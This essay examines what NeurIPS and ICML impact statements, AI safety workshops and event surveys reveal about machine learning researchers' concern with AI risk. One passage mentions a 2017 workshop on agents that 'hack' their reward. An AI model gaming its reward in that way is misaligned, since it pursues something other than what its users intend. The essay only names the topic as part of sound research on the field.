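Most machine learning papers are not about safety, but their authors can still mention that the work might do harm. The main conferences left this up to them until 2020, when NeurIPS began to ask every author about possible harm. ICML later did the same, so we can compare what researchers write when they have to discuss harm with what they write when they don't.

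### When nobody asked

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality it presented as desirable. Their list of values began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and grew to 59 as they found new ones. They also graded how far each paper discussed potential negative impacts. Forty percent of the papers had two annotators, whose grades for negative impacts agreed well.

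Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalization, continuity with earlier research, quantitative evidence and efficiency each appeared in 84% to 89%, and novelty in 77%. Only one paper discussed potential harm, and one more mentioned it. The other 98 did not mention it, although the 100 included papers on face-swapping and video synthesis.

Every paper in the sample predates the conference rules, so the result describes only what papers did before then. Birhane and colleagues also deliberately chose influential papers instead of typical ones. Machine learning had fewer real-world uses in 2008, which may partly explain why so few papers mentioned harm. But if half the papers and both mentions of harm came from the later years, the rate for those years would still be only 4%.

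Researchers may have been concerned about harm even if their papers didn't discuss it. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences, 68% wanted society to prioritise safety research more. As Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the papers show what authors think the community values. An author who worries about surveillance may still use her limited space for another experiment.

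Two larger studies have followed, but neither repeats the count of harms. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Seven of the values became more common in AI abstracts, but the study gives no figure for mentions of harm, which are unlikely to appear in abstracts. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, classified 101,919 arXiv papers from 2014 to 2024. They found that 12% had a main research question about society, and the amount of societal content rose and fell without a clear trend. They count a paper on detecting hate speech as societal, so authors can score highly without suggesting that their work could hurt anyone.

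### NeurIPS requires a statement

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors who thought it did not apply to their work could say so. NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that, of the 13 papers sent to ethics advisers after strong technical reviews, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

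Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt, read the 361 shorter statements, and concluded that 185 authors or teams (10%) had opted out. They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous, and the opt-out rate would be 7% if none of these counted as opt-outs and 11% if all of them did.

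Authors opted out in 25% of papers on theory and 24% of those on optimization, but in only 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on social aspects of machine learning. Many therefore probably opted out because they saw no connection between their work, such as a proof about convergence, and harm. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, although NeurIPS had told their authors that they could skip it. Some of these authors may have found the question worthwhile, and others may have feared that a reviewer would mark them down for leaving it out.

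Most authors put little work into their statements. The median length was 138 words. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half spent less than one. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, by contrast, had a statement of 4,337 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

### Which harms authors named

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, put the 2020 statements in random order and read them until new ones added little, which was after 300. They had no fixed list of harms. Nanayakkara grouped similar passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the grouping. These are some of the themes:

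| Theme | Share of statements | Example of a harm | Example of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | 24% | less accurate results for some ancestry groups | correcting a biased dataset |
| robustness and reliability | 21.3% | a method that is not robust | safer self-driving cars |
| privacy | 19.3% | easier surveillance | keeping data on the user's device |
| environment | 10% | energy use | cheaper computation |
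| labour | 6.3% | lost jobs | higher productivity |
| media | 6% | fake images | detecting fake news |

The shares include benefits as well as harms, so we can't conclude that 19.3% of authors thought their work might damage privacy. Some were promoting a method that protects it. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), which authors mostly presented as a technical advantage.

Neither study counts how many authors mentioned losing control of AI. Nanayakkara and colleagues don't list it as a theme, though some of their themes cover fewer than 20 statements, so it was probably rare. The word "safety" occurs 202 times in the full set that Ashurst and colleagues collected, so at most 11% of the statements contain it, and some of those are about things like self-driving cars. Long-term risks are also hard to count, because only 31 of the 300 statements in the smaller sample indicated when an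 impact might occur, usually only whether it was immediate. Ashurst and colleagues have published their dataset, so anyone could search it for phrases about loss of control and read the matches.

Even an exact count would be poor evidence of what researchers believe about this risk, because NeurIPS asked about the impact of each paper, not of AI as a whole. Ana, the hypothetical researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, works on reducing the memory that image models need. She could honestly write about energy use and fake photographs and leave out extinction, since her method hardly affects that risk.

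### Easier ways to comply

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors now had to state on the checklist whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Any discussion counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Authors could also answer "no". *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) did, explaining that it foresaw no serious harm beyond people misinterpreting the work.

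*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the later version of the checklist, which includes a question about positive and negative impacts. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational, but tells authors to point out any "direct path" to negative applications. Its examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control.

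Some authors now repeat this wording in their answers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper, says its authors know of no "direct path" to a specific impact. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) answers "N/A" on the grounds that the work has "no direct path" to a specific application. The first answer is easy to accept, but the second is more doubtful. NeurIPS's own example of a direct path is that better generative models could produce deepfakes, and a way to get more varied text from a language model could help spammers. Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are.

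ICML's impact statement is even easier to complete. The *Tool-Genesis* preprint (2026) retains the template's instructions, under which authors may copy a stock sentence where the societal implications are well established. The sentence says that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can paste it whether they think AI is harmless or expect a disaster.

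### What the rule changes reveal

| Papers | Rule | What authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 | none | 2% mentioned potential harm |
| NeurIPS 2020 | separate statement | 90% wrote one, and 80% used "negative" or a synonym |
| NeurIPS from 2021 | checklist | no comparable count |
| ICML | statement, with a stock sentence allowed | no comparable count |

The first two rows come from different kinds of papers and measure harm in different ways. The search for synonyms is crude, and a statement that lists only benefits still counts towards the 90%. But these differences can hardly explain a jump from 2% to around 80%. A change of opinion can hardly explain it either, since the share of ESPAI respondents who wanted more safety research took six years to rise by about 20 points. Most authors in 2018 could probably have named a possible harm if someone had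 asked, but they didn't mention any because the field did not expect them to. Authors in 2020 wrote about impact because they had to.

Ana's opinion could stay the same through all of this. She writes nothing about harm in 2019 and a paragraph about energy and fake photographs in 2020. In 2021 she ticks a box, and when she submits to ICML she pastes in the stock sentence. Someone who judged her concern by her papers would think it had appeared suddenly and then faded.

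Authors also have reasons to play down harm. The 2020 statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Markus and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that authors choose an optimistic tone with reviewers in mind. Conferences are so crowded that authors have strong incentives to overstate their contributions, according to *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025). Drawing attention to possible harms doesn't help them do that. ICML tries to counter this by telling reviewers to reward authors who are open about potential negative impacts, in the 2026 review form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

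A required statement is better evidence of which harms an author knows about than of how much she worries about them. The requirement also makes it harder to identify the few authors who would have discussed harm anyway. Before 2020, an author who discussed harm gave up space she could have used for results, which suggested that she thought the subject was important. Now her paragraph looks like everyone else's unless it is unusually long or specific.

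AI Impacts surveys conference authors and knows which papers they wrote, so before anonymising the answers it could compare each respondent's opinion on safety with the impact statement in their latest paper. If worried researchers use ICML's stock sentence as often as everyone else, the statements are not a useful measure of concern.

### Position papers

Authors who want to argue about safety can submit a position paper. ICML describes these as arguments about what should be done, and its reviewers mainly judge whether the argument is compelling. The 2025 conference had 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025), so position papers were about 2% of the two combined.

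Many position papers have nothing to do with safety. The 2025 titles in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a page of the computer science bibliography dblp, include "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work", but also one praising AI competitions as a way to evaluate models. In 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, listed a paper titled "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" among its contributions. There seems to be no published count of position papers by theme.

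Such a count would not show what share of researchers hold each view. People have little reason to write a position paper for something everybody accepts, and reviewers prefer positions worth debating. A search for "safety" would also return both papers arguing that the field worries too much about safety and papers arguing the opposite, so someone has to read them to tell them apart. Position papers are useful because their authors choose their own words, unlike people who sign an open letter, and have to defend their reasons to reviewers. They can show which arguments about safety researchers are prepared to make in public, and which of those their colleagues consider respectable enough to publish.

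### When a language model writes the statement

Researchers wrote the 2020 statements more than two years before ChatGPT came out. An author can now give a language model her abstract and get a fluent paragraph about misuse, bias and energy in seconds. A long or detailed statement is therefore no longer good evidence that its author spent time thinking about harm.

It is unclear how many authors do this. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that language models had altered 11.4% of the text at ICLR 2024 in the subject area that includes fairness, safety and privacy, and 11.3% in general machine learning. These estimates appear to describe reviews rather than papers, but they suggest that researchers were already using the models for routine writing, and no less when the subject was safety.

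Language models could raise or lower the number of harms that papers mention. They may list harms that the author would never have thought of, including loss of control, and the count would then rise without any growth in researchers' concern. Or they may help authors write a plausible reason why the question doesn't apply. An author might agree with everything the model wrote, but we can't tell that from the text.

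To look for the author's own thinking, one could give several language models the paper without its impact statement and ask each to write one. Any harm that appears in the real statement but in none of the generated ones is more likely to have come from the author. This method would miss researchers who sincerely share the standard worries, so it could identify some of those who had thought about harm but not count them all.

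## What do workshop attendance and submissions show?

Researchers choose whether to take part in AI safety workshops, whereas NeurIPS and ICML can require authors to write about harm. Attending a workshop means missing other sessions held at the same time, and submitting to one means writing a paper. Attendance and submissions could therefore measure interest in safety without a questionnaire, but organisers rarely publish the numbers, and those they do publish depend on much besides interest.

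### Ten years of safety workshops

The early organisers were trying to bring together AI safety and machine learning researchers, who rarely met. In the panel transcript *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), machine learning professor David Krueger recalled that researchers in his field had been "very hostile" to the idea ten years earlier. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind remembered the two groups as separate communities and said it had taken a lot of work just to get them to talk.

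In June 2016, ICML hosted a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will cope with new or hostile inputs, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgery as examples. Nobody seems to have published figures for that workshop's submissions, papers or attendance. The workshop returned at NIPS that December with 29 papers, according to *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-sponsored it. CSER describes all 29 as AI safety papers, but the organisers had also invited researchers from security and causal inference, according to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*.

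Three of the five organisers then helped run Aligned Artificial Intelligence at NIPS 2017. Its announcement, NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, is about systems that pursue something other than what their users intend, such as learning agents that "hack" their reward. There seem to be no published figures for this workshop either. Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's conference, describes near-term safety as mainstream and long-term safety as slowly becoming so. This was the impression of someone who cared about the subject and went to the sessions on it.

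*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) gives the fullest account of any of these workshops. About 100 people attended SafeML, and the organisers accepted 35 papers. They wanted to bring near-term and long-term safety research together, but only five of the papers were on long-term safety or value alignment. Of the other 30, 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Counting all 35 papers as signs of concern about advanced AI would therefore be wrong for about 30 of them.

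The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 believed it was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists 133 posters. More than a fifth of their titles contain "adversarial" or a related word, and only five contain "alignment" or a related word, though others are about alignment without using the term. One poster, about detecting anomalies in accelerator physics, fits the organisers' category of "monitoring" but is little evidence that its author was worried about AI.

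The workshop Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) started at NeurIPS in December 2023 and focused on the risks and harms of language models (NeurIPS, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, 2023). The organisers of the second edition said they wanted to encourage dialogue between the AI safety community and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (NeurIPS, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, 2024). The third took place in October 2025 at COLM, a newer conference on language models. COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025) links to the accepted papers, but a count of them would combine work from both communities.

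A dash in the table means no figure is readily available. The table includes SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference, because its organisers reported both submissions and acceptances.

| Workshop | Conference | Submissions | Papers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML 2016 | – | – | – |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS 2016 | – | 29 | – |
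| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS 2017 | – | – | – |
| SafeML | ICLR 2019 | – | 35 | about 100 |
| SafeAI | AAAI 2020 | 45 | 30 | – |
| ML Safety Workshop | NeurIPS 2022 | – | 133 | – |
| SoLaR | NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, COLM 2025 | – | – | – |

The paper counts can't show how fast interest in AI safety grew, because the two workshops differ in too many respects. The number of papers rose from 35 in 2019 to 133 in 2022, or 3.8-fold, while the number of main-track papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose less than twofold. But the 2022 workshop was held online, at a different conference, and offered large prizes, and each workshop's organisers defined "safety" differently.

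### Counting the people in the room

Organisers can count attendance in several ways, all of them imperfect. Registrations for a free event include people who never turn up. At a conference, one badge usually covers every workshop that day, so scans at the entrance show how many people came to the building but not which workshops they attended. Scans at the door of each room are more accurate, but they also count people who only looked in to find a colleague. A headcount misses people who were there only at other times. Online views may count the same person several times and include people who closed the video after a few seconds.

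These methods can give very different totals for the same event. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported that more than 50 people attended a series of safety talks and weekend workshops, but an average of only 15 attended each day.

The closest thing to an attendance figure for the 2022 workshop comes from a cost estimate made for the Center for AI Safety, which gave out the prizes. It put the cost at $110,000, or about $200 per participant, which implies about 550 participants, including people who submitted papers. People counted as part of the audience only if they followed at least one complete presentation. The estimators called their audience figures very rough and calculated the costs and benefits as if the workshop had not happened yet, so the 550 is closer to a forecast than a count. The schedule must also have affected who watched, since the workshop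 ran from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time, which is 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Beijing.

Even an exact headcount is hard to convert into a share of researchers. Suppose 400 of a conference's 16,000 registrants, or 2.5%, attend a safety workshop. Dozens of workshops run at the same time, and Ana, the hypothetical researcher who works on image models, may spend the day at one on efficient computation because her student has a poster there. If half of the people interested in safety choose another workshop, the number interested is 800, or 5% of registrants.

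The error can also go the other way, because some of the 400 may have come to support a friend. Let *H* be the headcount, *N* the number of registrants, *g* the share of the audience who came because of an interest in safety, and *q* the share of all interested registrants who chose this workshop. The share of registrants with an interest in safety is then

*gH* / (*qN*)

With *g* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, this gives the 5% above. If a quarter of the audience had no particular interest in safety, *g* is 0.75 and the result is 3.75%. If everyone who came was interested but only one in four interested people chose the workshop, *q* is 0.25 and the result is 10%. A headcount measures *H* but not *g* or *q*.

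Room size also limits attendance counts. If a room holds 400 people, the count will be 400 whether 500 or 5,000 wanted to attend, and a popular subject will seem to stop growing once the room is full. Conferences also assign rooms before they know how many people will come. Aligned Artificial Intelligence met in Room 201 B in 2017, while NeurIPS put a long-running workshop on optimization in Hall A. SoLaR moved from a set of numbered rooms in 2023 to a ballroom in 2024, which may reflect greater demand or just a different building.

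The number of registrants isn't an ideal denominator either, because some people leave before the workshops start and others register only for the workshops. If 10,000 of the 16,000 were still there on the day of the workshop, the 400 would be 4% of those who could have come.

A conference could avoid most of these problems by asking people at registration which three workshops they would most like to attend. Room sizes and scheduling clashes would not limit the answers, and the organisers could compare interest in safety with interest in every other subject. The answers would be a weaker measure of commitment, because ticking a box takes almost no effort.

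### What a submission adds

Submissions avoid the problem of the full room, and they take more effort than attending. But a workshop paper can be much less work than a main-track paper. SafeML recommended four pages and allowed work that was also under review elsewhere. An author who already had a paper on adversarial examples could shorten it in a day or two and get a second audience for it.

The timing of workshop deadlines encourages authors to submit papers that the main track has rejected. For 2022, the workshop chairs suggested a submission date of 22 September (NeurIPS, 2022), and many authors learn of main-track rejections that same month. A workshop gives them a quick way to present the work that year. Their submissions show that they had a paper that fitted the call, but not that they chose to work on safety.

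Prizes also attract papers. The organisers of the 2022 workshop offered $100,000, about $750 for each poster on the list. Half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about it. This required more than a conference's impact statement does, because a stock sentence would not have won anything. But someone who found the arguments unconvincing could still summarise them in an appendix to compete for a prize.

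The Center for AI Safety's estimators expected the prizes to bring in little new safety work. They assumed that the submissions would be hardly more relevant to safety than what the researchers would have done anyway, and that the benefit would come from a small shift in their later research. If they were right, the count of 133 posters mostly reflects how much existing research fitted a broad definition of safety.

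The number of papers a workshop accepts also depends on its standards. SafeAI accepted 30 of its 45 submissions in 2020, or 67%, but only 13 as full papers. A workshop on computational biology accepted around 50 of the 60 or more papers it received each year, according to ICML (2019). The main track of NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions. If two workshops each received 60 submissions, and one accepted 50 while the other accepted 20, someone who saw only the lists of accepted papers would think the first subject was two and a half times as popular.

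Selecting papers doesn't necessarily change the balance of subjects, however. Krakovna reports that half of the near-term submissions to SafeML were about adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted. The shortage of long-term papers is harder to interpret, because she doesn't say how many were submitted. The organisers may have received few or rejected many.

The number of papers doesn't show the number of researchers either. One person is the sole author of five of the 133 posters from 2022, and many of the other posters have five or more authors.

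If complete figures were available, the best measure would be the safety workshop's share of all workshop submissions at the same conference. A share accounts for the conference's growth. Workshops at one conference also have roughly the same calendar and pool of authors, so comparing them is fairer than comparing workshops at different conferences. The measure would still be imperfect, because each workshop issues its own call for papers and some don't invite papers at all.

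### Which workshops get a room

Researchers have to propose a workshop, and the conference's workshop chairs have to choose it over others. Apart from attendance and submissions, its selection shows that some people were willing to organise it and that chairs from outside the subject considered it respectable enough for a room and a day of the programme. But the chairs have to cover the whole field, so they might pick one safety workshop whether they received two good proposals or ten.

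The proposal for the NIPS 2017 optimization workshop cited the "packed to overpacked attendance" of earlier editions. Because organisers use attendance to support their next proposal, they have a reason to publish only good figures. The workshops with published figures may therefore have been more successful than the rest.

A small group can keep a series of workshops going for years. Jacob Steinhardt organised safety workshops in 2016, 2017 and 2022. Krueger did so in 2017, 2023 and 2024, and spoke at the 2019 and 2022 workshops. Krakovna was an organiser in 2019 and 2022. If these three had worked on something else, there would probably have been fewer workshops, even if everyone else had been just as interested. A year without a safety workshop may only mean that the usual organisers were busy, or that the conference had no topic-based workshops at all, as was the case at ICLR before 2019.

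### Meetings with a guest list

Researchers also hold separate safety meetings, often a day or two before a conference starts. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, runs Alignment Workshops for what *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) calls "top machine learning researchers and practitioners".

| Place | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 |
| Singapore, before ICLR | 23 April 2025 | over 150 |
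| San Diego, before NeurIPS | 1–2 December 2025 | over 300 |

The figures come from FAR.AI's own pages, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. Attendance about doubled between the Singapore workshop in April 2025 and the San Diego workshop that December. That doesn't mean interest doubled, because many more safety researchers live within easy reach of San Diego than of Singapore, and FAR.AI decides how many people to admit. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), kyungeunlim, a newcomer who attended the London workshop in March 2026, describes the bar to get in as higher than expected.

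When organisers control admission, the same attendance can reflect very different levels of interest. If one organiser invites 400 researchers and 300 come, and another fills 300 places from 3,000 applications, both report 300 attendees. The number of applications would be a better measure of interest, but it is also biased, because a selective meeting with well-known speakers attracts people who want to meet future employers. For an invitation-only event, the most useful figure would be the acceptance rate among invitees with no previous connection to AI safety.

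Travel grants can raise workshop attendance, and cuts to them can lower it, without any change in opinion. A researcher who pays her own way from Nairobi to San Diego shows considerable commitment. If the organisers pay for her flight and hotel, she needs much less interest in alignment to accept, especially when NeurIPS starts the next day. But without grants, attendance would leave out interested students who can't afford the trip.

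Some meetings are even more restricted, such as Constellation's *Unsupervised Learning 2.0* (2025), an invitation-only day for researchers from frontier companies and some independent organisations, who could come and go as they liked. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* describes TAIS, a free one-day safety conference in Oxford in May 2026, as open to people of all backgrounds, with or without research experience. Low attendance at the Constellation event would reflect its invitation list, while a large crowd at TAIS might include many people who have never trained a model.

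The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name includes both safety and ethics, and it draws people from policy as well as research. Attendance at its conferences would therefore be evidence about machine learning researchers only if the organisers reported their numbers separately.

None of these meetings has an obvious larger group to compare its attendance with. We can't divide the 300 people in San Diego by the number at NeurIPS, because some may have come only for the Alignment Workshop, and most people at NeurIPS had no chance to attend it. Like signatures on an open letter, attendance gives a minimum count of interested people. At least 300 people considered the subject worth two days of their time, three times the audience of SafeML in 2019.

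### How worried is an audience before the talk starts?

People who attend an event about AI risk may differ from others in their opinions as well as their interest. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the event, surveyed the audience beforehand and at the end, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Before the talk, the audience's median answer to a version of ESPAI's general question about extinction was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023.

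About 180 people attended the Harvard talk, and 129 of them answered the first survey. That response rate of 72% is far better by the usual standard than ESPAI's 15% in 2023, and the survey is probably a good guide to what the people in the room thought. But most of the selection happened earlier, when people saw the talk's title and decided whether to spend an evening on it. A survey at a safety workshop would have the same weakness, even if the room were full and everyone responded.

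The gap between 5% and roughly 50% is too large to put down to selection alone, because the two surveys differed in other ways:

- The audience was mostly not made up of researchers. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, on whom the published comparison is based, eight were faculty or academic researchers and 13 were retired.
- Soares and Kestin told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which ESPAI did not.
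- ESPAI respondents typed a number, while the audience chose one of seven bands. The middle band was 40–60%, with the label "roughly a coin flip", and it may have attracted people who had no idea.
- More than two years of rapid progress in AI separated the surveys, and researchers' own answers could have risen in that time.

Another question in the same survey allows a somewhat better comparison because two earlier polls used the same wording. The audience rated the claim, from the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. The wording can't explain these gaps, but the dates and populations differ, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

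Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain the audience's high estimates. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave similar probabilities to people who had read little. Those with little background may have come because they were already worried. If so, it would be hard to separate interest from concern in any audience of this kind.

A machine learning workshop should draw a less self-selected audience than this talk did. People already at the conference can easily walk over from another session, and a title such as "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" doesn't put off those who think fears of extinction are silly. We therefore can't use the Harvard figures to estimate how much more worried a workshop's audience is than the rest of the conference. But they do show that it would be a mistake to report a survey of such an audience as the opinion of the field.

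The timing of a survey also affects its results. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the audience's mean estimate had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 of the 89 choosing a higher band and six a lower one. Some may have felt that they ought to be more worried after hearing Soares, even though their answers were anonymous. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did. A survey at the end of a workshop measures both what people believed when they arrived and how the speakers influenced them, and that influence is probably larger when most of the audience is new to the subject.
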